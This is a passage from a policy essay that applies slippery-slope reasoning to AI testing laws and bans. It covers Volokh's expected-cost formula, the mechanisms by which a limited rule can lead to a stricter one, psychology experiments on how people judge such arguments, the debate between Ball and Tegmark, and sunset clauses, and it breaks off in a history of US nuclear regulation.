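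Volokh, in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, gives an example of how unreliable a promise to go no further may be. In 1993 an official on the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and that the commission mainly wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns. This doesn't show that the first rule caused the second, and the official may have been sincere, but she couldn't bind the people who made the later decision.

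### Weighing the risk

Volokh breaks the choice into how good A is, how bad B is and how likely A is to lead to B. These can be combined into a rule, which is to refuse A if

[P(B given A) − P(B given no A)] × cost of B > benefit of A

where P means probability. (B is now the feared decision, rather than the lost benefits it stood for in the earlier calculation.)

Suppose a testing law would do 10 units of good and a ban would do 100 units of harm. The objection then succeeds only if the law raises the chance of a ban by more than 10 percentage points. Raising the chance from 5% to 12% adds 7 units of expected harm, so the law is still worth having, but raising it from 5% to 20% adds 15 units, which is more than the good the law does.

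The strength of a slippery-slope argument against a law depends on how much the law raises the chance of a ban, not on how likely a ban is overall. If a ban would do 100 units of harm and is 60% likely with the law and 58% likely without it, refusing the law would give up 10 units of benefit to avoid 2 units of expected harm. This holds even though a critic could truthfully say that a ban will probably follow the law.

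Rules that do little fail the formula most easily. A reporting law worth only 1 unit fails if it raises the chance of a ban by more than one percentage point. Volokh thinks that where one step tends to lead to another, it can make sense to presume against even small restrictions unless they have great benefits. His reasoning suggests nearly the opposite of the common defense that small rules are too minor to fight over.

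A slippery-slope argument also depends on how bad B would be. Tegmark wants a ban on superintelligence, so the warning that a standard might lead to one gives him no reason to oppose the standard. Even someone who opposes a ban today might later support one for good reasons, such as clear evidence that the next models would escape human control. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, call this the presentism objection: a slippery-slope argument seems to assume that people today judge better than people will in the future. The best response is to count only the chance of an unjustified ban.

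### Slopes that run both ways

Refusing A can also lead to B. Volokh mentions that voters might turn against opponents of A who seem obstinate. With AI, refusing A seems more likely to lead to B through a disaster. If an untested model helped someone start an epidemic, a frightened legislature might ban much more than it would have regulated beforehand.

The table shows how this could work over ten years. The numbers are invented.

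| | No testing law | Law that halves the risk of disaster | Law that does nothing about disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of a ban after a disaster | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a ban without a disaster | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Total chance of a ban | 13.6% | 11.4% | 16.8% |

Both laws triple the chance of a ban in quiet times, as a critic might fear. But the effective law prevents so many disasters that it lowers the total chance of a ban by 2.2 percentage points. If a ban does 100 units of harm, this reduction raises the law's value from 10 units to 12.2. The useless law raises the total chance of a ban by 3.2 percentage points and has no offsetting benefit, so a legislature should refuse it.

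Ball is close to the last column because he doubts testing, while Tegmark is in the middle one because he is confident in it. Even if they agreed completely about how politicians behave, they could still disagree about whether the slippery slope is a reason to reject the law.

The thalidomide scandal gives some support to both. It revived a stalled drug bill, which shows that disasters can produce strict laws. But Congress acted even though most of the harm was abroad, so a country that tested its own AI models carefully might likewise face calls for a ban after a foreign model did serious damage. The law would then reduce the chance of a ban by less than the table suggests.

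### Which numbers can anyone estimate?

Researchers can roughly estimate the chance that a limited rule leads to a ban by looking at how often this happened with other technologies. The chance of a ban without the rule is harder to estimate, but they can look at similar countries or states that never adopted the rule, and at how often governments responded to past disasters with very strict laws. All of these estimates will be imprecise for AI, because it only partly resembles the older technologies.

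The chance of an AI disaster is a guess, as the gap between Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90% shows, and how much a test would reduce it is also a guess. The harm from a ban is almost as hard to estimate, because it depends on what the banned systems would have done for people.

Even the historical record is an imperfect guide to how often slides happen. Rizzo and Whitman distinguish a slippery-slope argument from a slippery-slope event, which is the slide itself. If people believe the argument, they may refuse A or resist B, and the event never happens. A record with few slides could therefore mean that the danger was small or that the warnings worked. People probably also remember the small rules that grew and forget the ones that stayed small, which would make slides seem more common than they are.

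The formula is still useful when the inputs are this uncertain, because it gives the critic a definite claim to defend. In the first example, the critic has to argue that the law would raise the chance of a ban by more than 10 percentage points, not just that it could lead to one.

### Logical, vague and causal slopes

Stancu (2026) points out in *Where do slippery slopes live* that philosophers have no agreed definition of the slippery-slope argument. In his 1992 book on the subject, Douglas Walton distinguishes four types of slope, which depend on precedent, vague concepts, causes, or a combination of the three.

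A logical slope works mainly through precedent. If the reason for accepting A is just as good a reason for B, people who accept A will find it hard to refuse B. Writing in 1985 about such slopes in court decisions, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the acceptable case before the judge the "instant case" and the feared later one the "danger case". Rizzo and Whitman give the example of Skokie, an Illinois village that tried to stop a Nazi march in the 1970s. A federal appeals court struck down the village's ordinance, reasoning that if the trauma of Holocaust survivors could justify a limit on speech, then anger or unrest might justify one too, and nothing would be left of the constitutional right to free speech.

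So the stated reason for an AI law matters as well as its text. "Nobody should release software that might do harm without permission" applies to a translation app as much as to a frontier model. A much safer precedent is "Nobody should release a system that could kill thousands of people before anyone can withdraw it", because it applies to very few products.

A vague-boundary slope depends on small steps that each seem harmless. It rests on the sorites paradox, in which losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough of them does. The compute thresholds in AI laws are an obvious candidate for this kind of slope. Nobody can explain why a law should start at 10^26 FLOP rather than 10% lower, and 22 cuts of 10% would bring the threshold just below 10^25, where the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill begins.

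The slippery-slope argument doesn't prove that the two thresholds are equivalent, because many small differences can add up to a large one. It might be right as a prediction, if legislators approve each cut to the threshold because the new number is so close to the last. An arbitrary number may even help prevent this, since everyone can see when somebody proposes to change it. Rizzo and Whitman list arbitrary stopping rules among the ways to cope with slopes.

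In a causal slope, A changes the world in a way that makes people want B. Rizzo and Whitman describe how limiting the retail price of a product such as milk could lead farmers to produce less of it. Shoppers facing a shortage might then vote for limits on what farmers pay for cows. Similarly, if required tests delayed American AI models, customers might switch to foreign ones, and lawmakers might respond by restricting those too.

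*Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020), by the philosopher Martin Hinton, argues that only the logical kind of slippery slope is a distinct form of argument, and that the causal kind is an ordinary argument from bad consequences. This seems right, and it helps both sides of the AI debate. Ball's warning that an approval body would become political is a forecast, so it needs evidence, but its form is no reason to dismiss it.

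Hugh LaFollette argues in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that even when a causal slippery-slope argument is good, there is usually a better way to make the same point. For example, a critic who fears that an AI regulator will end up banning everything could instead object that the bill lets the regulator refuse any model without giving reasons. That is a fault in the bill itself, which its sponsors could fix.

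### When is it a fallacy?

Textbooks often list the slippery slope as a fallacy. Most scholars prefer to define a fallacy as a deceptively bad argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*. Walton thinks a slippery-slope argument is a fallacy only when its user claims too much.

People most often overstate a slippery-slope argument by treating a chain of likely steps as certain. LibreTexts' *Slippery Slope Fallacy* gives a chain of three steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. The chance of reaching the end is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so it is wrong to call the end inevitable.

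But a 51% chance of reaching B may still be a good reason to refuse A. If B would do 100 units of harm and couldn't happen without A, the expected harm is 51 units, far more than the 10 units of benefit in the earlier example. If each step had a 40% chance, the chance of reaching B would be only 6.4%, the expected harm would be 6.4 units, and A would be worth doing. So even an unlikely slide can justify refusing A if B is bad enough, though the benefits of A may be large enough to outweigh a likely one.

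Besides the presentism objection, Rizzo and Whitman set out two reasons economists might suspect a deeper mistake in slippery-slope arguments. The first is that people can refuse B when the time comes, so the argument assumes they are automatons. Volokh's definition avoids this problem because the people who choose B may be different from those who chose A and may want different things. The second is that if A leads to B, A should look bad from the start and tempt nobody. That would be true if everyone could foresee the consequences, but the argument is useful because some people haven't noticed them.

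Volokh accepts that the mere possibility of a slide is not enough reason to reject a policy. Creating a police force can lead to arming it, then to officers who shoot innocent people and eventually to a police state, and in some places all of this has happened. Most people want a police force anyway. A critic who names a possible path from AI testing to a ban, but doesn't compare its likelihood with the benefits of testing, is using reasoning that would also rule out a police force.

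### What makes people believe it?

Psychologists have tested whether people judge slippery-slope arguments by the two things that should matter, how likely the predicted outcome is and how bad it would be. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, gave 60 students four short arguments each, on subjects such as euthanasia and identity cards, and varied both factors. The students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse. Three repeats of the experiment produced much the same result. Even with all 313 participants combined, there was no clear sign that people multiply likelihood by badness, as the formula does.

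Their second experiment tested how widening a category affects later judgements. Students read that Finland protects areas with an unusually high number of large animal species. Officials had protected areas with 224 and 259 species and refused to protect areas with 114 and 149. One group then learned that officials had also protected an area with 218 species, and another group learned of one with 194 instead. Both groups had to decide about a new area with 179.

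None of the 15 students who were told the first area had 218 species thought the new area qualified, but 11 of the 15 who were told it had 194 did. Other students rated how convincing they found a warning that protecting the first area would lead to protecting the new one. Their average rating was 2.6 out of 10 when the first area had 218 species and 4 when it had 194, so the warning was more convincing in the case where most students thought the new area qualified. In a follow-up, 40 students made the decision twice, first after hearing about the area with 218 species and then after hearing about the one with 194. Only a minority said the new area qualified the first time, but half did the second time.

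*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) gives further evidence for this explanation. When the two ends of a slope are similar, people are more likely to put them in the same category, and they find the argument stronger. By this reasoning, a law for models above 10^26 FLOP is more likely to spread to slightly smaller models than to chess programs. But the participants were students judging imaginary cases, without lobbyists or elections, so the experiments are poor evidence of how often legislatures extend laws from one case to similar ones.

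Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, ran 15 studies on who finds slippery-slope arguments convincing, with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Most used everyday warnings, for example that one cookie tonight will lead to ten tomorrow and then to regaining 15 pounds. Conservatives rated these as more logical than liberals did, with an average correlation of about 0.24, while political extremism made no consistent difference. The warnings deliberately avoided politics, so people might respond differently to one about a law they already dislike.

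Two of the studies suggest that slippery-slope arguments appeal partly to intuition. When Anderson et al. told participants to think carefully and hid the rating scale for ten seconds, the average rating fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale. In another study, warnings seemed less logical without their middle step. This is a reason to be wary of detailed stories, because regaining weight by eating ten cookies can't be more likely than regaining it by any route. A critic who describes every step from a testing law to a ban makes the story more persuasive, but the detail should raise anyone's estimate of the risk only if there is evidence for the steps.

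People of different political views use slippery-slope arguments. In *On a slippery slope to intolerance*, Adelman and colleagues (2021) developed a measure of people's general tendency to think this way, using samples totalling 5,974 people. The measure predicted agreement with real slippery-slope arguments from across the political spectrum. Supporters of AI regulation use such arguments too, as when they warn that letting AI do some of the research on its successors will end with humans losing control.

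### Good rules that fail

Fear of a slippery slope can defeat a law that most legislators think is good, even if the outcome they fear never happens. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 40 want both a testing law and a ban, 25 want the law but not a ban, and 35 want neither. The law has 65 supporters. But if the 25 in the middle expect that passing the law will lead 11 of them to support a ban, giving it 51 votes, they may all vote against the law to prevent this. The law would then fail by 60 votes to 40.

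Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency". It gives people who want testing a reason to make a ban harder to pass, because that could win them the votes they need. He suggests that constitutional rights can help, since gun owners with a secure right to own guns can accept modest rules with less fear of confiscation. Courts can help by being slower to require that a rule for one group also cover similar groups. Legislators can write a compromise that gives each side something, so that neither looks like the clear winner and gains momentum for its next demand.

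An AI law could use these ideas. It could list the harms a regulator may consider and require a two-thirds vote to add another, since Rizzo and Whitman list supermajority requirements as a defence against slippery slopes. It could also pair required tests with something developers want, such as a deadline by which the regulator must either approve a model or explain what is wrong with it. These protections would be weaker than a constitutional right, because a later legislature could usually repeal them by an ordinary vote.

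Who supports a rule also affects how much people fear the next step. Volokh argues that it can be reasonable to oppose even minor proposals from groups that also want much broader ones, unless the minor ones are clearly very good. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for both safety standards and a prohibition on superintelligence, so an opponent of prohibition has some reason to examine its milder proposals more closely. That opponent has less reason to be suspicious of California's SB 53, because Ball supported it while opposing a ban.

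## How can a limited rule lead to a stricter one?

Anyone who warns that required testing will lead to a ban should be able to explain how. Volokh lists six ways in which registering guns could lead to confiscating them. Registration might make people see gun ownership as a privilege, seem too small to be worth fighting, give gun-control groups momentum, or discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer voters to defend gun ownership. It would also let the police know which houses to search, and it might give them legal grounds for a warrant. He finds only the last two fairly plausible for guns. Different ones may be plausible for a law that requires developers to test frontier models.

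### Cheaper enforcement

A first rule can make a second one cheaper to adopt. Volokh imagines voters deciding whether to put cameras on street lamps. In principle, 60% want cameras with face recognition, 20% want cameras without it, and 20% want no cameras. But 30% of each of the first two groups think any cameras would cost too much. Face recognition would therefore get only 42% of the vote, while plain cameras would get 56% and pass. Once the cameras are up, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

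A testing law would probably create a register of developers and large training runs, and a government that later wanted to stop such training would know where to send inspectors. A register makes a gun ban much easier to enforce, because millions of people keep guns at home. Frontier developers are much easier to find, because they advertise their models and their data centres can use as much electricity as a city. The American government had no trouble finding Anthropic when it withdrew the company's models in June 2026. A register of the largest developers would therefore make a ban only slightly easier to enforce, but a register of everyone who owns powerful chips would help much more.

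Volokh points out that a government could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. Similarly, an AI law could leave the technical records with independent auditors, give the regulator only the test results, and forbid anyone to use the register for any other purpose.

Volokh, in *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, also asks what tools, experience and legal powers a first rule would give the government. A wider approval scheme would look less risky if officials had already tested models for five years. Legislators probably shouldn't try to prevent officials from gaining that experience, since it would also teach them which tests are useless. Legal powers are easier to limit. A law could let the regulator delay the release of an untested model but not stop anyone from training one.

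### Weak compliance

People who opposed a law may still dislike seeing others break it. Volokh, in *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, gives the example of William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition before it passed but then supported harsh measures to enforce it. Volokh also imagines a country where marijuana is legal and any change needs 55% support, to show how such people can tip a vote.

| Order of preference | Share of voters | Legal to mild ban | Mild to strict ban | Legal to strict ban |
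|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, mild, strict | 10% | No | No | No |
| Legal, strict, mild | 20% | No | Yes | No |
| Mild, legal, strict | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| Mild, strict, legal | 10% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strict, legal, mild | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict, mild, legal | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A strict ban fails if it is proposed first, but it passes if a mild ban is already in place. This is because the voters in the second row would rather have no ban, but think a law that people ignore is worse than a strict one.

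A limited AI rule could easily lead to a stricter one. If a testing law carried only a small fine, a company might run a token test, release its model and pay. Some people who never wanted the law would then support prison terms or a requirement for government approval. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill already argue like this about companies' voluntary safety promises, so a government can start down this slope without passing a law. The best protection is to put a scale of penalties in the first law, rising from a fine to the suspension of the untested model. This would give legislators a way to deal with a company that cheats without affecting companies that comply.

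A rule can also be replaced because it is too much work to apply. Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* describes how courts abandon fine distinctions that require many debatable decisions. The Future of Life Institute's tiers depend on whether a system is "strong" in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and an overworked regulator might prefer a simple cap on training compute. But this kind of slope often leads to a looser rule. The US Supreme Court came within one vote of giving up its exception for obscenity, partly because the test was so hard to apply. An AI law is less likely to become stricter or looser in this way if officials can check compliance with a few measurements.

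### Small steps and changed opinions

Few people own a .50-calibre rifle, so most would not form an opinion on a ban. Volokh suggests that a series of small changes like this can add up to a large one that people would have resisted. Journalists make this more likely because they prefer a new story to a later step in an old one. Some supporters of a larger change plan to achieve it in steps. The mayor of Stockton, California, said of a ban on assault rifles that "it does have to go one step at a time".

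Frontier developers are rich and would notice every step toward a stricter rule. University researchers and hobbyists have fewer lobbyists, so a lower compute threshold that covered them might pass with little debate if its sponsors called it closing a loophole. A law could require anyone proposing a new threshold to estimate how many developers it would add compared with the original law, rather than with the latest version.

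A law can also change what people believe. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, might reasonably think it dangerous because Congress consulted experts and banned it. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complicated subjects where many people have no firm opinion and trust the legal system. The effect is therefore more plausible for frontier AI than for guns, since most Americans made up their minds about guns long ago.

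People may also remember a rule as broader than it was. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police didn't need a warrant to record the phone numbers a person dialled, partly because callers know from their bills that phone companies keep such records. When Congress debated internet tracking in 2001, both sides treated the ruling as a guide but overlooked this reason, which didn't apply to the internet. A law to stop AI models from helping with bioweapons might likewise be remembered as the law that lets the government decide which models are safe. Legislators can write the narrow purpose into the text, though Volokh gives examples of courts and commentators ignoring limits that judges had stated plainly.

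A middle option also tends to look reasonable. In one experiment, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Once a country requires testing, licensing becomes the middle option between testing and a ban, and no wording in the law can prevent this.

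Voters may also give a law credit for good luck. If the chance of an AI disaster were 2% a year without testing, there would still be about a 90% chance of five years without one. Supporters could still point to five quiet years as proof that testing works and ask for more of it. Volokh advises opponents of further steps to insist on a sound way of evaluating the law while others still need their votes. For AI, this could mean counting the dangerous faults that developers had missed and required tests found, and the months of delay the tests caused.

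### Power and momentum

A limited rule can lead to a stricter one by changing who has political power. Suppose half of all voters own guns, and 20% of owners and 75% of non-owners support a handgun ban. The ban gets 47.5% of the vote and fails. If compulsory safety classes then discourage people from buying guns, and ownership falls to 40% of voters, the ban gets 53% and passes, although neither group's opinions have changed.

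AI users are the closest counterpart to gun owners here, and testing a few frontier models a year would hardly reduce their number. It might even increase it by making people more confident in the products. Volokh notes in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* that people who start using a valuable public service become a constituency for keeping it, and people who start using a useful chatbot probably do the same. A ban on existing models may therefore become harder to pass over time.

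If testing costs drove out small developers, the remaining large ones could afford stricter rules and might welcome them as a barrier to new competitors. The regulator's staff and the auditing firms would also gain from a wider law. To limit these pressures, governments could pay for small developers' tests and set the regulator's budget so that it doesn't grow with the number of models it covers.

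A victory can also make a movement look stronger than it is. After the House of Representatives passed a gun-control bill in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, said that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress had been broken. Legislators can't observe a lobby's strength directly, so they judge it by its latest win or defeat. Opponents of regulation can benefit too. New York's repeal of its state prohibition law in 1923 encouraged campaigners against national Prohibition.

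Volokh's remedy is a compromise that gives each side something. This works better than splitting the difference, because a smaller restriction is still a victory for the people who wanted restrictions. An obvious trade for AI in the United States would be to require federal testing and ban separate state rules for AI models. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed the ban on state rules in 2024. But a later Congress could repeal one part of the deal and keep the other, and Volokh, in *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, leaves open whether such deals can last.

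### Judging a proposal by its sponsors

Most voters have no time to work out which of these mechanisms a bill might set off, but they can often find out who wrote it. The sponsors usually know better than the voters what they will ask for next. Volokh therefore distrusts mild proposals from groups with wider aims, although this resembles the fallacy of attacking a person instead of an argument. He would be most suspicious if the group's leaders already support the stricter rule, or if the mild rule is too weak to achieve the group's goals.

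Both are true of the Future of Life Institute, because a test for bioweapons knowledge would not stop a company from building the superintelligence that the institute wants prohibited. An opponent of prohibition can safely assume that the institute would ask for more after winning a testing law, but that is little evidence of whether the second proposal would pass.

Volokh concedes that judging a proposal by its sponsors has drawbacks. People spend more time attacking each other, and those who are embarrassed by their real reasons have to invent others. The habit can also defeat good safeguards. A supporter of testing could reject a deadline for the regulator because the people proposing it want no regulation at all, and if everyone reasoned this way, nothing would pass. Legislators should read the bill rather than rely on who sponsors it, though relying on sponsors is sensible for voters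 with little time.

### Words that stretch

Rizzo and Whitman show how a vague word can let officials apply a rule much more broadly without anyone amending it. They imagine cases on a scale from 0, where an official clearly should not act, to 1, where the official clearly should. Officials treat two cases alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. They act on a case at 0.95, then on one at 0.9 because it resembles the first, then on one at 0.85. By continuing this way, they eventually act on a case at 0.1, which is plainly wrong.

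The meaning of "harm" could widen in this way in an AI law. A regulator might first refuse a model that gives complete instructions for making a virus, then one that explains a difficult laboratory technique, and finally one that summarises a virology textbook well. "Reasonable" has the same problem, because often the only way to find out what counts as reasonable is to look at earlier decisions. Rizzo and Whitman add that politicians sometimes choose vague words to pass a hard decision to an agency.

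Precise wording doesn't always prevent a slide toward stricter rules. Rizzo and Whitman call a standard "empirically vague" if it is clear in theory but nobody has the information to apply it. One example is the proposal in *Affirmative safety* to keep the risk from AI-enabled bioweapons below 1 in 100,000. The number looks precise, but officials who couldn't measure the risk would have to compare each model with the last one they approved or refused, and the slide could begin again.

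Defining harm by its size helps keep a rule limited. California's SB 53 concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which excludes rude chatbots and bad legal advice. But a size threshold doesn't specify how likely the incident must be, so a testing law should also name the tests and the passing scores.

### Ball's regulator with nothing to do

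Ball worries mainly about what interest groups would do with a regulator once it existed. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses California's SB 1047 as the example. The bill then proposed a Frontier Model Division to guard against catastrophes. Ball writes that if terrorists did use AI to attack a water plant, the FBI would take over. If no such threat appeared, the division's staff would have little to do except file safety certificates, and they would look for ways to prove their value.

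Ball then imagines parents starting to teach their children at home with AI. Public schools lose pupils, and California's very powerful teachers' unions complain to legislators. The division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models the parents use. Its staff look again at a developer's certificate and ask whether the company can really "reasonably assure" that its model is safe. They demand documents and perhaps sue. Grateful legislators give the division more staff and wider powers. Under the version of the bill Ball was discussing, the division could also lower the compute threshold for models adapted from an existing one, bringing most educational AI under its control.

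The story is persuasive because it requires only a vague standard, a regulator that depends on politicians and a group with something to lose. No official has to be dishonest, and the law doesn't have to mention schools.

In his debate with Tegmark, Ball used job losses as his example. According to Shapira's transcript, he said he wouldn't worry if the nine Supreme Court justices voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He expected all nine to decide that a beneficial GPT-7 was unlikely to do so. But he said a panel that included union representatives and could also consider the economy might block the same model because it would displace workers. Tegmark agreed that people had signed the superintelligence statement for many reasons, but replied that whether to have safety standards and what they should require are "two separate questions". He said he would gladly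 start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

Tegmark is right that we shouldn't reject a list just because a bad item might end up on it. But Ball is predicting who will control the list in ten years, and in his story about schools, the unions get their way without adding anything to the list, by using a word that was there from the start. A regulator under similar pressure could decide that almost any quantitative case was not "good" enough. Tegmark's light requirement would be much safer if the law also fixed the method of calculation and the pass mark.

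Experience in medicine suggests that a rule's wording matters a great deal. The FDA judges whether a drug is safe and effective, not how it affects employment. When it approved cimetidine in 1977, which helped to make most stomach-ulcer operations unnecessary, surgeons had no legal ground to object that they would lose work. But many American states require a new hospital to prove that the community "needs" it, and existing hospitals can often oppose the application. They have used this right to keep competitors out. An AI law should therefore exclude economic effects from the regulator's criteria and give a developer's rivals no formal role in its decisions.

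Changes to SB 1047 in August 2024 dealt with part of Ball's complaint. They removed the Frontier Model Division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and exempted models adapted for less than $10 million. The governor later vetoed the bill.

### Who gets the blame?

A regulator can become stricter even if no interest group pushes it. An official who approves a dangerous product may face hearings and headlines, but people harmed by a delay usually don't know that earlier approval could have helped them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Frances Kelsey received a medal from President Kennedy for holding up thalidomide, but an official is unlikely to receive one for approving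 a good drug three months early.

Suppose an AI model would bring $1 billion in benefits if it is safe and do $4 billion in harm if it isn't. Approving it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 20%. An official who expects ten times as much blame for a dollar of harm as for a dollar of lost benefit will approve it only if the chance is below about 2.4%. This makes the standard about eight times stricter without any change to its text.

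The imbalance is smaller when people know they are waiting. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures for life-threatening diseases. AI companies would complain about a delay, but the public might discount their complaints as self-interest, and a patient whose cure arrives two years late because researchers lacked a tool would never find out. A law could require the regulator to publish an estimate of the lost benefits with every refusal or long delay. These estimates would be rough, but journalists and legislators could question the regulator about them.

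### Fixed thresholds and legal limits

Writing a threshold into the statute would have stopped Ball's imaginary regulator from lowering it. Any number is arbitrary, but people may defend it anyway if they can't agree on a replacement. Some writers call such a line a "Schelling fence", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same choice without communicating. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a good candidate because it is a round number and several American rules have used it. A legislator who would have preferred 3 × 10^25 might still defend it, for fear that one change would lead to more. Legislators have to set the threshold early, because each change can alter the opinions of the people who decide on the next.

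Rizzo and Whitman warn that people can move from arguing about individual cases to arguing about the line itself. If a state may execute a murderer with an IQ of 71 but not one with an IQ of 70, somebody will ask why the line isn't at 69. They think a presumption can hold better than an absolute rule, because it lets officials deal with a hard case without moving the line. An AI law could presume that any model above 10^26 FLOP needs testing but let a developer prove that a particular one, such as a weather model, does not. But each exemption could become an argument for the next, and the law could slide towards requiring no tests.

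A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers over time. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP for its largest model and doubles this every year will cross 10^26 in a little over three years, even if its models are far behind the frontier. Legislators could let the regulator raise the threshold but require a new law to lower it. That would prevent the slide Ball fears, but passing a law would be too slow if a new training method suddenly made much smaller models dangerous.

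Constitutions set the firmest limits. Volokh notes that supporters of the US Constitution offered checks and balances, and later the Bill of Rights, to people who feared that even a small federal government would grow. The government grew enormously anyway, but he thinks the Constitution probably slowed its growth and made it possible to agree on a government at all. He adds that a right can create its own slippery slope, as judges extend it until they strike down even the modest rules it was meant to make acceptable.

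An ordinary law could give developers a weaker protection, the right to release any model that passes the published tests. Some American states wrote their gun permit laws this way. In these "shall issue" states, officials had to give a permit to anyone who met the listed requirements, while officials in "may issue" states could still refuse. The Supreme Court struck down New York's "may issue" law in 2022. A "shall issue" rule for AI would protect developers from pressure over jobs or schools, but it would also force the regulator to approve a model that passed every listed test and was dangerous in a way nobody had foreseen. The rule therefore suits familiar products better than the most capable new models, for which the regulator would need a narrow emergency power to refuse approval.

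### Deadlines and courts

Deadlines counter the temptation to delay, but they can also lead to careless approvals. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. A sensible AI law would let a developer release a low-risk system if the regulator missed its deadline. If the regulator missed the deadline for a high-risk system, it would have to explain in writing what evidence was missing, and the developer could appeal.

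Courts are better at stopping a slow expansion of a rule than at correcting a single refusal. Since 2024, American judges have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves, whereas before they often accepted the agency's reading. This should make it harder for a regulator to stretch "harm" to cover unemployment. But a lawsuit over a refusal can easily take more than a year, and a frontier model may lose most of its commercial value in a few months. A developer that depends on the regulator's goodwill for its next model may also decide not to sue. A small specialist tribunal that had to rule within a few weeks would be more useful to such a developer.

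### Do expiry dates and reviews remove rules?

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a law on a fixed day unless legislators renew it. Supporters then have to win a second vote to keep the law, whereas without the clause opponents would have to win a vote to repeal it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) report that such clauses help controversial laws pass, because critics know they will get another chance to argue.

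A study of Israel's parliament, summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2017), found that most of the temporary laws it covered had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislators always renew them. In the United States, the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to disarm the public, wrote in 1996 that the federal ban on assault weapons was useful mainly as preparation for confiscating guns. But Congress had limited the ban to ten years, and it lapsed in 2004.

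The evidence on regulations is less encouraging. A review of international experience by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that expiry and review clauses had done little to reduce regulatory burdens. Rules usually have influential supporters, who are still there when the rules come up for renewal. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that American states began to adopt sunset laws in the 1970s and that several later repealed or replaced them. It describes the research as mixed.

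By October 2016, North Carolina had reviewed 8,017 rules under a 2013 law that made review compulsory, according to the John Locke Foundation (2016), which supports the policy. The state left 60% unchanged, sent 29% back for agencies to adopt again, and marked 11% for removal. That is a real effect, but the figures don't show how many of the rules marked for removal still mattered to anyone, and it is much easier to remove an obsolete rule than to relax one that people still fight over.

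The Mercatus Center's *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* argues that agencies often don't take reviews seriously unless a rule expires when nobody reviews it. But automatic expiry can go too far, because a government hostile to a testing law could end it by not reviewing it. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* describes a plan the US health department adopted in early 2021, under which many of its regulations would have lapsed if it failed to review them in time. The next administration withdrew the plan.

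Expiry dates could also make Ball's problem worse. A study described in the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* found that legislatures use the threat of expiry to influence what agencies do. If legislators had to vote every four years to keep an AI regulator, the teachers' unions would know when to apply pressure. The renewal vote would also be a convenient time to make the law stricter. It would be safer to let the testing requirements expire but give the regulator's leaders fixed terms and a budget that runs past the vote.

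Scheduled reviews of individual tiers are probably more useful for AI than an expiry date for the whole law, because regulators can relax the rules for familiar systems and keep them for new ones. The FDA can already move a medical device to a lower class, but an official who does this risks the same blame as one who approves a product. Legislators could reverse the default, so that each type of system drops one tier after, say, three years unless the regulator publishes evidence that it is still dangerous. The most capable models should be an exception, since three years without an accident would be little evidence that a new model is safe if it can do things the old ones couldn't.

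## Did limited rules grow into bans in other technologies?

The five histories in the table each began with a limited rule, and they ended differently.

| History | First rule | Strictest point | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Licences for private reactors, 1954 | Tighter rules after the Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | The regulator is loosening its rules |
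| Recombinant DNA, United States | Voluntary pause on some experiments, 1974 | Federal guidelines, 1976 | Most experiments need no federal approval |
| Genetically modified crops, European Union | Case-by-case approval, 1990 | No approvals, 1998–2004 | Many imports allowed, few crops grown |
| Smoking, Princeton | Limit on cigarette machines, 1993 | Ban in all public places, 2000 | A state law bans smoking in most indoor public places |
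| Embryo research, Britain | 14-day limit, 1990 | The same limit | Scientists want 28 days |

### Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear power began under a ban on private reactors, because a 1946 law gave the federal government a monopoly on them. Congress ended the monopoly in 1954 by letting private companies build reactors under licence. The rules for those companies then grew stricter for decades.

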